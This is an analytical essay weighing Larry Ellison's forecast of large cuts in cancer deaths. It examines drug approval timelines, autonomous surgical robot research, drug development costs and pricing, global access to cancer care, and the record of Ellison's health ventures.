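Surrogates can make a drug look better than it is. *Efficacy and Safety Evidence Supporting Cancer Drug Approvals in Switzerland (2001–2020)* pools 194 randomised trials of new cancer drugs. The drugs reduced the risk that the cancer would grow or return by 45%, but the risk of death by only 24%. Serious side effects were 26% more common. Part of the gap probably arises because some control patients later switched to the new drug, which would hide some of its effect on survival. But the gap can also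 mean that a drug doesn't help. In 2024 Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 accelerated cancer drug approvals that were at least five years old, and found that later trials had confirmed a benefit to patients in only 43%.

Regulators have also tried to speed up their own work. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers for drugs it considers national priorities, aiming to review them in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. In February 2026 its leaders said they would normally require one main trial instead of two, though the agency had long accepted one for many cancer drugs. Britain aimed to cut the time it takes to set up a trial from about 250 days to 150 by March 2026.

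The FDA has become stricter about survival. In draft guidance published in August 2025, it asked companies to assess survival in randomised cancer trials even when they use another main endpoint. A two-month review would move the approval of the faster drug in the example from January 2033 to July 2032, but the company would still have to wait for the 380 deaths.

### Treatments that could be in use by 2031 and 2036

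The same two speeds give the latest date a drug could enter human testing and still be approved by each of Ellison's deadlines.

| Approval by | Latest start at average speed | Latest start at the faster speed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2031 | April 2021 | September 2025 |
| October 2036 | April 2026 | September 2030 |

After a regulator approves a drug, health services have to agree to pay for it and doctors have to learn when to use it, so it seems reasonable to allow another two years for wide use. Many drugs never get that far. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* examined 190 drugs from 2004 to 2011 and found that only 49% made a list of the top 3,000 products within ten years. Some of the drugs were for rare diseases, where low sales do not mean failure.

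By October 2031, the new treatments in wide use will mostly be ones already approved or now in phase 3. Moderna's melanoma vaccine is the clearest candidate. Zovegalisib, Relay's breast cancer drug, could be another if its phase 3 trial succeeds, and accelerated approval might add a few drugs now in phase 2. A lung cancer vaccine would probably come too late, unless results from the first phase 3 trial arrive well before June 2030, when they are expected.

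By October 2036, many more cancer treatments could be available, including lung cancer vaccines, a pancreatic cancer vaccine and a good number of drugs now in phase 1 and 2 trials. AI could also contribute drugs that nobody has designed yet. At the faster pace of development, these would have to enter human trials by about September 2028 to be in wide use by the deadline, though a few exceptional drugs could start later and use accelerated approval.

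The FDA approved 16 cancer drugs in 2025, including a new injectable form of Keytruda, according to *FDA 2025 Cancer Drug Approvals*. At that rate, it would approve about 160 more in ten years. Even twice that many would not fulfill Ellison's forecast unless some could cure common cancers that have already spread, and few if any drugs now in phase 3 have shown signs of doing that.

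## Robotic cancer surgery

Surgery already cures many people whose cancer has not spread, and Ellison expects robots to perform it far better. According to Or-El, he forecast in October 2026 that the robots would be cheaper and nearly perfect, and that they would see individual cells and might remove only the cancerous ones.

Removing cancer cells one at a time is impractical. A tumour a centimetre across contains roughly a billion of them, so a robot that removed a thousand every second would take more than eleven days. Ellison more plausibly means that the robot would cut along the tumour's exact edge and leave the tissue beyond it. Surgeons can't do that now because they can't see exactly where the edge is.

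### How surgeons remove a tumour today

*Velocity Optimization via Thermal Imaging Enhances Autonomous Tumor Resection* (Riaziat, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual operation for tongue cancer. The surgeon marks the outline of the tumour, plans a cut 5 mm outside it, and follows that line with an electrosurgical tool, which heats the tissue to cut it and control bleeding. The surgeon then cuts underneath the tumour to free it. If the cuts are too close to the tumour, cancer may stay behind, and if they are too far away, the patient loses more healthy tongue than necessary.

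A pathologist then slices the removed tissue and checks under a microscope whether cancer cells reach its outer surface. If they do, the margin is *positive* and the surgeon may have to operate again. The slices cover only a small part of that surface, so even a clear result can miss cancer.

*Transoral robotic reconstruction of a posterior palatal defect* describes one such case. The surgeons removed a tumour from a woman's palate with what looked like a safe margin, but the pathologist found less than 1 mm of healthy tissue at the narrowest point. The surgeons decided on a second operation with a margin of at least a centimetre, which meant taking part of her hard palate and a molar. A surgeon who could see the cancer cells might have avoided the second operation.

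Mohs surgery, the layer-by-layer method Ellison used as his example in 2025, comes closest to what he wants. The surgeon maps and freezes each layer of skin and examines nearly its whole outer edge while the patient waits. If cancer remains at one spot, the surgeon takes the next layer from that spot only. In a Dutch trial of facial basal cell cancers that had already come back once, about 4% returned again within ten years of Mohs surgery, compared with 13.5% after ordinary removal. The method works well on skin because the surgeon can easily reach it and wait between layers. Surgeons can't keep a patient's abdomen open for hours while someone prepares slides of each layer.

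### Robots that surgeons steer

Surgeons used the da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, for about 3.15 million operations in 2025, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026). The surgeon sits at a console and moves a pair of controls, and the robot's arms copy the movements inside the patient. A surgeon controls every movement of the robots used in American operating rooms, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025). A surgeon also steered the humanoid robots that took part in two gallbladder operations on live pigs in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), and the team placed the clips by conventional keyhole surgery.

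Early results were encouraging. *Robotic Surgery in Otolaryngology and Head and Neck Surgery* cites a series in which 25 of 27 patients with tonsil cancer had clear margins. But only a comparison with other surgery can show whether the robot helped, and the randomised trials have given mixed results.

| Cancer | Comparison | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Rectum (China, about 1,200 patients) | Robot v ordinary keyhole surgery | Cancer returned near the original site within three years in 1.6% v 4.0%; survival about the same |
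| Bladder (United States, 350 patients) | Robot v open surgery | 72% of both groups alive without progression at two years |
| Prostate (Australia, 326 patients) | Robot v open surgery | Similar urinary and sexual function at two years |
| Cervix (several countries, 631 patients) | Keyhole surgery, about 16% of it with a robot, v open surgery | 86% v 96.5% alive without recurrence at four and a half years |

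The rectal trial is the best evidence that a steadier instrument can improve cancer control, probably because the pelvis is narrow and hard to work in. In the cervical trial, women who had keyhole surgery did worse, although most of those operations did not use a robot. Nobody had expected this, since surgeons had been using the method for years, and researchers still disagree about the cause. A robot that looks more precise can still leave patients worse off, so autonomous robots will also need randomised trials with years of follow-up.

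### Seeing cancer cells during an operation

A robot that cuts along the tumour's edge must first detect that edge in living tissue. One method is to give the patient a dye that glows in or around cancer. In a trial published in 2023, surgeons removed breast tumours in the usual way and then used a dye called pegulicianine to look for cancer left in the cavity. They found and removed some in 27 of 357 women. But the dye detected only 49% of the margins that contained cancer, and it falsely marked about 15% of those that did not.

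Dyes also work only near the surface. Their near-infrared light passes through just a few millimetres of soft tissue, according to *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026), and its brightness doesn't reliably show how deep the tumour lies. Ultrasound reaches deeper, but it can't cross the air gaps that cutting opens up. So during kidney surgery, surgeons usually scan once, mark the surface and work from memory as they cut below it.

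AI does much better with microscope images. FastGlioma, a program that researchers in Michigan and California described in 2024, checks fresh samples from the edge of the cavity during brain tumour surgery. A laser microscope images each sample without the usual staining, and within about ten seconds the program estimates how much tumour the sample contains. FastGlioma missed dangerous leftover tumour about 4% of the time, compared with nearly 25% for the methods surgeons normally use.

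This is already close to seeing individual cells, but it works on small samples outside the body. To do the same inside a round cavity 3 cm across, a robot would have to scan about 28 square centimetres of surface. If each image covered 3 mm by 3 mm and took ten seconds, the whole cavity would take about 52 minutes. A faster scanner could make that practical. The robot would then scan, remove tissue wherever it found cancer and scan again, as in Mohs surgery but inside the body. This seems achievable within ten years for some tumours, though the robot would still miss cancer cells hidden behind a healthy-looking surface.

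### Planning and making the cut

Kilmer and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, have demonstrated the most complete autonomous tumour removal so far. Their robot operates on gel kidney models made from patients' CT scans. A depth camera records the visible surface, and a neural network, trained on simulated operations on that patient's kidney, infers where the tumour and the planned 6 mm margin lie beneath it. The robot plans the next cut, a person checks the plan, and the robot lifts the tissue with a vacuum gripper and cuts. It then images the kidney again, because lifting and cutting change the kidney's shape.

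The robot removed all eight tumours with clear margins, in 77 cuts. When the researchers let it look only once, at the start, it failed in all four attempts. In three of them it cut into the tumour, probably because it did not allow for the tissue stretching.

A surgeon also removed four of the model tumours, all with clear margins.

| Average per tumour | Robot | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Closest cut to the tumour | 2.2 mm | 0.6 mm |
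| Kidney tissue removed | 11.6 cm³ | 5.2 cm³ |
| Time | 12 minutes | Under 4 minutes |

The robot's margins were more even than the surgeon's, but it removed more than twice as much kidney, partly because it had a 6 mm target and the surgeon had no set target. The robot's average error was 1.6 mm, the width of about 80 to 160 typical cancer cells, which are each 0.01 to 0.02 mm wide. It inferred the tumour's position from the shape of the kidney rather than looking for cancer cells, so it could not have found a thin strand of cancer that the CT scan had missed.

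Heat also limits precision. If an electrosurgical tool moves too slowly, it burns healthy tissue, and if it moves too fast, the tissue snags and the cut drifts. Surgeons watch the tissue and adjust their speed, while earlier autonomous robots used a fixed speed and injured more cells than surgeons did. Riaziat and colleagues added a thermal camera that lets the robot adjust its speed during the cut. In tests on excised pig tongues, this reduced heat injury by up to 52% and improved accuracy by up to 59% compared with fixed speeds. But a tool that cuts with heat can't separate two neighbouring cells without killing both, so Ellison's robot would need a different tool for the last fraction of a millimetre.

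### Bleeding, breathing and live animals

The best-known autonomous operation was part of a gallbladder removal, not cancer surgery. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and Hansen, 2025) describes the robot that performed it, another from Johns Hopkins. One AI model monitors the operation and generates short instructions in ordinary language, including corrections when something goes wrong, and a second model turns them into movements. The robot learned from captioned videos of surgeons at work. It carried out 17 tasks, such as finding, clipping and cutting the duct and artery, but was slower than a surgeon, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*.

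The robot succeeded on all eight gallbladders without human help. Axel Krieger, who led the research, compared it to a self-driving vehicle that can "navigate any road, in any condition", according to GDN Online. Eight organs already removed from pigs are limited evidence for that comparison. They did not bleed or move with the animal's breathing, and removing a gallbladder for gallstones does not require a surgeon to find a hidden tumour edge.

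Bleeding can quickly block a surgical robot's view. In *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control*, Fan, Eagleson and colleagues (2026) pumped artificial blood through pig spleens and cut them. Their robot sucked away the blood and sealed the wounds with heat, treating an average of 82.9% of the bleeding surface across seven injuries. It did not attempt to pack wounds or tie off vessels, which surgeons also do to control bleeding. Fan and colleagues note that breathing can cause errors in software that tracks blood by its movement. Their experiment did not test this problem because the spleens had been removed from the body.

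Researchers have begun testing autonomous surgical robots on live animals. Krieger's earlier robot, STAR, performed autonomous keyhole surgery on a pig in 2022, New Atlas reported. In 2026, Yee and colleagues in Seoul attached sensors to surgeons' ordinary instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four live rabbits. They used the recordings to train a robot to remove the appendix, and it succeeded in three of four other rabbits. In the fourth, a safety control stopped one arm before the AI could act, and a surgeon finished the operation. All four of these rabbits survived the week of observation.

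The robot was in control for 15 to 34 seconds in each successful operation. A surgeon positioned the instruments and told the robot when to move from one phase to the next, because the software meant to recognise the phases matched the surgeon's judgement only about a quarter of the time.

| Robot | Test | Result | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Pig gallbladders outside the body | 8 of 8 | None during the procedure |
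| Kilmer and colleagues | Tumours in gel kidneys | 8 of 8 | Checked each plan and asked for 20 new ones |
| Yee and colleagues | Appendixes in live rabbits | 3 of 4 | Chose each phase |

Robots' surgical skill could improve rapidly with better AI and more data, since Kilmer and colleagues trained their network entirely in simulation and Yee and colleagues needed little more than two hours of recordings. Robots could plausibly perform some steps of cancer operations by themselves within ten years. But Riaziat and colleagues note that commercial robots for soft tissue still have little or no autonomy, and no robot in these experiments removed a real cancer from a living animal or person.

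### How many deaths perfect surgery could prevent

Even a perfect operation removes only the cancer that the surgeon or robot can reach. An American trial published in 2022 tested whether local treatment of the breast tumour, mainly surgery, helped 256 women whose cancer had already spread. Half had drug treatment alone, and half had local treatment as well. After three years, about 68% of each group were alive. Surgery can cure a few patients with limited spread. About one in six people who have bowel cancer metastases removed from the liver are still alive ten years later, but surgeons choose these patients because they have few tumours, all within reach.

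Norwegian researchers examined death records from 2005 to 2015 and found that metastases contributed to about two-thirds of deaths from solid tumours. The remaining third includes many deaths from brain, liver or pancreatic tumours that surgeons could not remove safely. A better robot might make some of these tumours operable. But pancreatic cancer usually returns even after a successful operation, often in the liver.

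Perfect surgery could also prevent some metastases, because a tumour that grows back can spread. Pooled trials of breast cancer treatment suggest that preventing four recurrences near the original site prevents about one death over 15 years.

The Lancet Oncology Commission on global cancer surgery estimated in 2015 that about 80% of people with cancer need an operation at some point. Positive margins occur in about 5.5% of operations to remove part of a kidney, according to Kilmer and colleagues, and occurred in about 17% of the women in the breast dye trial, so 10% is a reasonable average. Suppose that every one of these cancers would otherwise return, and that perfect surgery would prevent all of the recurrences. The calculation for the 2.11 million Americans diagnosed in 2026 is then

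2,110,000 × 80% × 10% × 1/4 ≈ 42,000 deaths prevented

or about 7% of the year's 626,000 cancer deaths. Recurrence is deadlier in some other cancers than in breast cancer. If one death were prevented for every two recurrences, the figure would be about 13%. But many patients with positive margins never have a recurrence, and others already get radiotherapy or a second operation, so the true figure is probably a few percent.

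Robots could save more lives in countries where many patients cannot get even ordinary cancer surgery, provided that hospitals there can afford them.

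## Cheaper treatment and wider access

Ellison expects drugs to become cheaper and easier to get, according to Or-El, and he promised that the new treatments would reach the whole world, not only the rich. About two-thirds of cancer deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, according to the Global Burden of Disease study. If rich countries eliminated all their cancer deaths by 2036 and nothing changed elsewhere, the world total would fall by only about a third.

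### A house built by robots

Ellison based his argument about cost on housebuilding, Or-El reports. If labour makes up 80% of a house's cost and robots build it, he said, the cost could fall by 80%, though the seller would still take a profit.

This assumes that the robots work for nothing. If labour is a share *L* of the total cost, and robots do the work for a fraction *c* of what people charge, the total falls by

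*L* × (1 − *c*)

Robots that cost a quarter as much as builders would therefore make Ellison's house 60% cheaper. Labour is a smaller share of hospital costs, about 56% according to the American Hospital Association. If machines did half of that work at a quarter of the cost, hospital costs would fall by 21%.

Surgical robots don't yet save labour in this way. A da Vinci costs roughly $2 million, and a surgeon still has to operate it. Reading medical images is a better example for Ellison's argument. Hatoni opens his article with a story, apparently Ellison's, about a child with a broken leg. The doctor couldn't interpret the X-ray and the radiologist was unavailable, so the family waited for the radiologist's assistant. AI can already do some of this work, as the Swedish mammography trial showed.

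### The cost of making and developing a drug

The labour argument is weakest for drugs. Keytruda, which Moderna and Merck give with their melanoma vaccine, had $31.7 billion in sales in 2025. Before discounts, a year's treatment costs about $208,000 in the United States and $80,000 in Germany, according to a 2026 investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

Very little of that pays for manufacturing. In *Applying a cost-based pricing model for innovative cancer treatments*, Heine, Thielen and colleagues (2024) assume that an antibody like Keytruda costs about €55 a gram to make. A vial holds a tenth of a gram, which would cost about €5.50 to make, and its American list price was €5,350. If robots eliminated the manufacturing cost entirely, the buyer would save about 0.1%.

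Research costs far more, mainly because most drugs fail. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a company spends about $85 million developing one successful cancer drug. Only about 4% of candidates that enter laboratory and animal testing reach the market, and paying for the failures raises the figure to $596 million. Adding the return investors could have earned elsewhere during the years they wait for their money brings the total to $1.21 billion.

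AI could reduce these costs considerably. Sertkaya and colleagues account for failed drugs by dividing the cost of most stages by the chance that a drug entering that stage will eventually be approved. Repeating this calculation with higher success rates gives a rough idea of the possible savings.

| What AI changes | Average spending per approved cancer drug, before the cost of capital |
|---|---|
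| Nothing | $596 million |
| Phase 1 success rises from 62% to 85% | $511 million |
| Laboratory and animal testing costs nothing | $424 million |
| Phase 2 success doubles from 27% to 54% | $369 million |
| All three | $264 million |

Faster trials would also reduce the cost of capital. But the largest saving in the table comes from phase 2, where AI-designed drugs have so far done no better than other drugs.

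Development costs vary widely between drugs, and a few expensive ones raise the average. In *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) studied 38 drugs for various diseases. The mean cost, including failed drugs and the cost of capital, was $1.31 billion, but the median was $708 million. Excluding two drugs lowered the mean by about a quarter.

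### Why a lower cost may not mean a lower price

Companies could save this money and still charge the same prices. Wouters, Berenbrok and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs*, compared the research costs and prices of 60 drugs and found no relationship. They conclude that American drug companies "charge what the market will bear". Their sample covered only about a sixth of the drugs approved in the period they studied, because companies rarely publish what they spend on each drug.

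Better treatment doesn't explain the prices either. *An analysis of US net cancer drug launch prices and clinical efficacy* found that the typical price of a new cancer drug, after discounts, rose from about $100,000 in 2008 to $200,000 in 2022. The more expensive drugs did not have better results.

Merck and its critics disagree about how much Keytruda cost to develop. Robert Davis, Merck's chief executive, told Congress in 2024 that the company had invested $46 billion in researching, developing and manufacturing the drug. Public Eye's *Swiss consumers pay a 88% mark-up for cancer drug Keytruda* puts research and development at about $1.9 billion, or 1.2% of sales, rising to about 3% when failures are included. Public Eye is a campaign group and its estimate relies on average trial costs, and outsiders can't check Merck's number. But even $46 billion is only about 28% of the $163 billion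 in Keytruda sales that ICIJ has counted since 2014, so if all that work had cost nothing and Merck had passed on all the savings, the price would have been about 28% lower.

Patents are a large part of the explanation. A patent stops other companies from selling copies, generally for 20 years from the application. Keytruda's original patents expire in 2028, but ICIJ found at least 1,212 patent applications around the drug in 53 countries and territories. These could help Merck hold off competitors for another 14 years.

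Prices also depend on who is bargaining. Within the United States, a 200 mg dose of Keytruda can cost from $5,858 to $43,800, according to Nordic Life Science's *New investigation about Merck's tactics to sustain high prices*. In 2003 Congress barred Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, from negotiating drug prices. It has since allowed negotiation for some drugs, starting in 2026.

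A drug may remain expensive for some buyers even after its patent ends. Generic copies of imatinib, the pill that transformed the treatment of chronic myeloid leukaemia, reached the American market in 2016. In January 2022, the businessman Mark Cuban's new online pharmacy offered a month's supply for $47 and listed the usual retail price as $9,657.

AI could bring prices down indirectly by making it easier to design competing drugs. It could also push them up by dividing patients into smaller groups. The basic form of the model that Heine and colleagues use is

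price = (research cost ÷ number of patients + manufacturing cost) × (1 + profit margin)

Covering $600 million in research costs would take $1,000 from each of 600,000 patients, or $100,000 from each of 6,000 patients with a rare mutation. Heine and colleagues found that a price based on costs would be €52 to €885 for a vial of Keytruda, which treats many common cancers. For daratumumab, which treats a rarer blood cancer, it would be €31,941 for the first year, well above the actual list price.

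Merck says Keytruda's price reflects its value to patients and health systems. The drug industry also argues that its successful products must pay for the failures, as *Comparison of Sales Income and Research and Development Costs* explains. This argument has some merit, since investors would not pay for risky research without the chance of a large profit. But the profits seem much larger than necessary. *Financial challenges of being on long-term, high-cost medications* cites an estimate that cancer drugs bring in $14.50 for every dollar spent on research and development. AI gives governments a better argument for lower prices, though they would still have to negotiate them.

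### Treatments made for one patient

Manufacturing matters much more when a company makes each treatment for one person, because it can't spread the cost of a batch over thousands of patients. CAR-T cell therapy, which treats some blood cancers, is the best example already in use. Doctors collect T cells from the patient's blood, and a laboratory adds a gene that helps the cells recognise the cancer. It then grows the cells, tests them and sends them back for doctors to infuse.

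*Nature* reported in March 2024 that commercial CAR-T treatments cost between $370,000 and $530,000, before hospital fees. Manufacturing accounts for only part of that price. German researchers estimated in 2020 that a non-profit centre could make one patient's cells for about €60,000. The commercial products then cost roughly €320,000 in Germany.

An Indian company, ImmunoACT, sells a CAR-T treatment called NexCAR19 for about a tenth of the American price. It benefits from lower wages and makes its own virus for carrying the gene into the cells instead of buying an expensive one. According to *Nature*, it also saved money by avoiding costly automated equipment. This is nearly the opposite of Ellison's plan. Replacing skilled workers with robots saves little where wages are low, though robots may eventually become cheap enough to make it worthwhile.

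Personalised mRNA vaccines should be cheaper to make than living cells because the chemistry is simpler. Each one still needs its own sequencing, production run and safety checks, and Keytruda adds to the cost.

### What patients in poorer countries lack

In South Africa, one dose of Keytruda costs $4,904, about ten times a typical household's monthly income, ICIJ reports. Julio Ramirez, who runs the cancer unit at a public hospital in Guatemala, had enough of the drug for only two of his many patients. He said he would give it to whoever arrived first. Even in richer countries, some patients raise the money from strangers. ICIJ found 632 online appeals for Keytruda in 51 countries.

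New drugs can use up a small budget. *Methodology to Forecast Volume and Cost of Cancer Drugs* estimated that Botswana needed about $2.3 million a year to buy drugs for its most common cancers. Two antibodies, used by about 10% of patients, accounted for 66% of that cost. They cost roughly 17 times as much per patient as the drugs for everyone else.

Many patients can't get older forms of care either. In a 2017 World Health Organization survey, only 26% of low-income countries said pathology services were generally available in their public hospitals and clinics. Without pathology, doctors often can't confirm that a patient has cancer or choose the right drug. The Lancet Oncology Commission estimated in 2015 that fewer than a quarter of the world's cancer patients get safe, affordable and timely surgery. That year, an international task force found that about nine in ten people in low-income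 countries had no access to radiotherapy.

Basic cancer drugs are also often unavailable in poorer countries. In 2021 Adam Fundytus and colleagues published a survey of cancer doctors in 82 countries about the medicines they considered most essential. Depending on the drug, 9–54% of doctors in poorer countries said it was available to everyone who needed it, compared with 68–94% in rich countries. Some of these figures are old, and access has improved in places, but a WHO survey of 115 countries published in 2024 found that only 39% covered basic cancer care for all their citizens.

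These shortages compound when a patient needs several services. Suppose a woman with breast cancer needs pathology, surgery, radiotherapy and drugs, and each reaches half of the patients in her country. If the chances are independent, she has about a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of getting all four. AI that made pathology available to everyone would double her chance, but only to 12.5%. Someone would still have to take the biopsy, and a laboratory would have to prepare the slide. The share of patients who get all four is probably higher in practice, because people who miss one service tend to miss others.

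### How long a cure takes to spread

Doctors in rich countries cure more than 80% of children with cancer, but in many poorer countries the figure is below 30%, according to the WHO. Several of the main drugs for childhood leukaemia are more than fifty years old and off patent.

The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of nearly all cervical cancer, has spread slowly too. Regulators first approved it in 2006, but in 2024 only 31% of girls worldwide had received it. In England it cut cervical cancer by 87% among women who were offered it at age 12 or 13. Cervical cancer still kills about 350,000 women a year. Even perfect coverage would have prevented few of those deaths so far, because women usually die of the disease decades after the age at which girls are vaccinated.

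Hepatitis C is a fairer comparison for Ellison's forecast, because modern drugs cure people who already have it. The virus also causes many liver cancers. The FDA approved sofosbuvir, the most important of these drugs, in December 2013. Combined with other drugs, it cures more than 95% of patients, usually in about twelve weeks. A course first sold for $84,000 in the United States, but generic manufacturers eventually offered one to poorer countries for as little as $60. The WHO estimated that by the end of 2022, nine years after approval, doctors had diagnosed 36% of people with hepatitis C and treated 20%.

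If regulators approved drugs in January 2027 that cured every cancer, and those drugs spread at the same pace, they would reach about 20% of patients by the beginning of 2036. Cancer deaths would then be about 20% lower than otherwise, well short of the 50% reduction that Ellison's forecast requires.

Cancer drugs would probably spread faster than this. Hepatitis C often causes no symptoms for decades, so most people who have it don't know, while cancer patients and their families would demand a cure immediately. International campaigns can also widen access. *Target prices for mass production of tyrosine kinase inhibitors* (Hill, Gotham and colleagues, 2016) notes that cheap generic drugs had brought HIV treatment to more than 13 million people, and argues that manufacturers could mass-produce some cancer pills in the same way. But reaching that many people with HIV took nearly twenty years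 after effective drug combinations became available in 1996.

Egypt cut its hepatitis C infection rate from about 10%, one of the highest in the world, to below 0.5% in just over a decade. The government negotiated low drug prices, supported local generic production and tested most of the adult population in 2018 and 2019. Doctors treated more than four million people. The campaign needed only a blood test and a course of tablets. A cancer cure in that form could reach patients just as fast, but one that required a biopsy, an operation and a vaccine made for each patient would depend on hospitals and laboratories that many countries lack.

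## Ellison's health ventures and what they have produced

Ellison had been paying for medical research for almost thirty years when he made his forecast. He has funded a charity for research on ageing, a cancer institute that grew into a much larger research organisation, a software company for cancer clinics and at least two diagnostic companies. Oracle spent another $28.3 billion on Cerner. Some of this has produced good science and useful software, but neither his institutes nor Oracle has yet brought a new cancer drug or vaccine to patients.

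### Research on ageing

In 1997 Ellison set up the Ellison Medical Foundation with advice from Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist. The foundation gave grants to university scientists who studied why bodies age. A typical award paid one researcher $100,000 to $150,000 a year for four years. At its height the foundation spent around $40 million a year. Ellison had given it about $430 million by 2013, when it stopped making new grants for research on ageing. For comparison, the US government's National Institute on Aging had a budget of about $1 billion that year.

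Some of the foundation's scientists studied how cells repair their DNA, which has some bearing on cancer. But this was basic research, which usually leads to papers and trained scientists, and it is hard to say which later treatments it contributed to.

### From Los Angeles to Oxford

In 2016 Ellison gave the University of Southern California $200 million for a cancer institute, the Lawrence J. Ellison Institute for Transformative Medicine. Its founding director was David Agus, a cancer doctor at the university. Agus wanted engineers, mathematicians and physicists to work alongside oncologists in a Los Angeles building where doctors would also see patients. The building opened in October 2021, according to Agus.

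One of its best results came in 2020. Nikhil Naik, Agus and colleagues trained a neural network to tell from an ordinary biopsy slide whether a breast tumour had hormone receptors. Hormone-blocking drugs work only on tumours with these receptors, and laboratories normally use an extra stain to detect them. Given one tumour with receptors and one without, the network scored the first higher 92% of the time. A tool like this could help patients get existing drugs at hospitals that can't afford the extra stain, but it would not provide a new treatment.

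The institute bought property in Oxford in December 2021. By 2023 it had become the Ellison Institute of Technology (EIT), with plans for a campus at the Oxford Science Park that would include laboratories and a clinic for cancer treatment and prevention. The campus was due to open in 2027. EIT also began working on food, climate change and government. In December 2024 it formed an alliance with the University of Oxford, starting with at least £130 million for joint research, and in September 2025 it gave the university's vaccine researchers £118 million to study how the immune system fights infection.

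John Bell, formerly Oxford's senior professor of medicine, became president of the institute's Oxford site in 2024. In August 2025 Ellison announced that Santa Ono, an immunologist who had run the University of Michigan, would help lead the institute. Bell left within weeks, and Ono became president.

By late 2026 the Ellison Institute of Technology (EIT) was hiring scientists and publishing research, but cancer was no longer its obvious focus. Its website lists programmes in generative biology, plants, pathogens, AI and robotics, medical materials and devices, immunity, lithium-air batteries and economics, along with the African trial network. No programme has cancer in its name, although some of the research may well be relevant to it. EIT's *EIT economists set out a blueprint for a sustainable 21st century health* describes a report on how poor health and slow economic growth reinforce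 each other in Britain. Its *New EIT team to pioneer plant science innovation* introduces a team that will work on food supplies.

Generative biology is probably the programme most likely to lead to new kinds of cancer treatment. Its scientists want to design and write long stretches of DNA so that cells can do things they don't do in nature. Jason Chin is well suited to lead it, since his group in Cambridge replaced a bacterium's entire genome with a synthetic one in 2019. But the Ellison Institute of Technology's *Generative Biology Institute announces research group leaders* shows that EIT was still recruiting the founding team in 2026. Ellison's later deadline would probably require a drug to be in human trials by about September 2028, which a new laboratory could hardly expect to achieve.

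### Project Ronin

Agus and Ellison also founded a company, Project Ronin, in 2018 with Dave Hodgson, who had worked for the drug companies Pfizer and Roche. Its software was meant to help cancer doctors make decisions based on each patient's data, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Q&A* (2023). The program combined symptoms that patients reported from home with their medical records, so that staff could step in before a side effect became an emergency. Ellison had this kind of monitoring in mind in March 2023, when he predicted fewer hospital admissions.

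On 1 March 2024, Project Ronin's executives told staff in a memo that they were closing the company and laying everyone off, according to Bloomberg Law's *Larry Ellison's Cancer Software Startup Project Ronin Is Closing* (2024). The company had about 150 employees. It had struggled to attract paying customers and had run out of money, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Larry Ellison's cancer startup is shuttering*, which cited the technology news site The Register.

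Ellison was worth well over $100 billion at the time, so he could have kept the company going, but he seems to have decided it wasn't worth more of his money. Jewish Business News (2024) pointed out that Oracle's ownership of Cerner didn't save the company either, even though the purchase had brought Oracle thousands of health care customers.

Part of the problem may have been that many American hospitals earn money each time they admit a patient. If monitoring prevents an admission, the hospital pays for the software and loses the income, while the patient's insurer saves money.

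Despite the closure, there is evidence that monitoring helps patients. In 2017 Ethan Basch and colleagues reported on a randomised trial of 766 people with advanced cancer at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. Those who regularly reported their symptoms online lived for a median of 31.2 months, compared with 26 months for those given usual care. A larger trial at 52 American cancer practices, with final results published in 2025, found no difference in survival, although patients who reported their symptoms went longer before their first emergency visit. If every cancer clinic in the country had bought Project Ronin's software, it would probably have made treatment safer and more comfortable but had little effect on deaths.

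### Two diagnostic companies

In 2022 Ellison invested in Imagene AI, an Israeli company whose software examines scanned biopsy slides, Jewish Business News reported. The software looks for biomarkers, features of a tumour that help doctors choose a drug. Genetic tests can find many biomarkers but often take a week or more. Some mutations slightly change the shape or arrangement of cancer cells, so a neural network trained on slides from sequenced tumours can learn to predict the mutation from the image.

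Imagene may be the Oracle partner whose slide-reading software Ellison praised in October 2025, in which case he was praising a company he had invested in. The software could get some patients onto the right drug sooner, but it can't help people for whose tumours no effective drug exists.

Ellison was also an early investor in Theranos, a blood-testing company that said it could run many tests on a few drops of blood. Its machines never worked as promised. The company closed in 2018, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. Many other wealthy people made the same mistake, but Ellison's investment shows that his backing is weak evidence that a medical technology works.

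### Oracle and Cerner

Oracle completed its purchase of Cerner in June 2022, the largest acquisition in its history. Cerner's electronic health record system was old, and Ellison wanted to rebuild it on Oracle's cloud, connect hospitals' records and add AI. How quickly Oracle can get software like this into hospitals is the important question for the forecast.

The best-documented results come from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the largest public hospital system in the United States. The VA chose Cerner's electronic health record (EHR) system in 2018 and switched on the first site in October 2020. A fault then sent thousands of doctors' orders, such as referrals and scans, to a queue that nobody was checking. The VA found that this had harmed at least 149 patients. This happened before Oracle owned Cerner, but Oracle took over fixing the system. The VA largely stopped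 the rollout for years because of technical problems and errors, then resumed it in 2026 (Olsen, 2026, *VA deploys Oracle EHR to 4 medical centers in Ohio, Kentucky*).

By September 2026, 17 of the VA's 170 medical centres were using the system, and the ceiling on the contract had nearly tripled to $27 billion (Hughes, 2026, *Lawmakers to subpoena Oracle execs as EHR project costs rise*). The $17 billion increase equals about 60% of what Oracle paid for Cerner. The VA hopes to finish as early as 2031, which would require adding about 30 centres a year from 2027. It added 11 in the first eight months of 2026.

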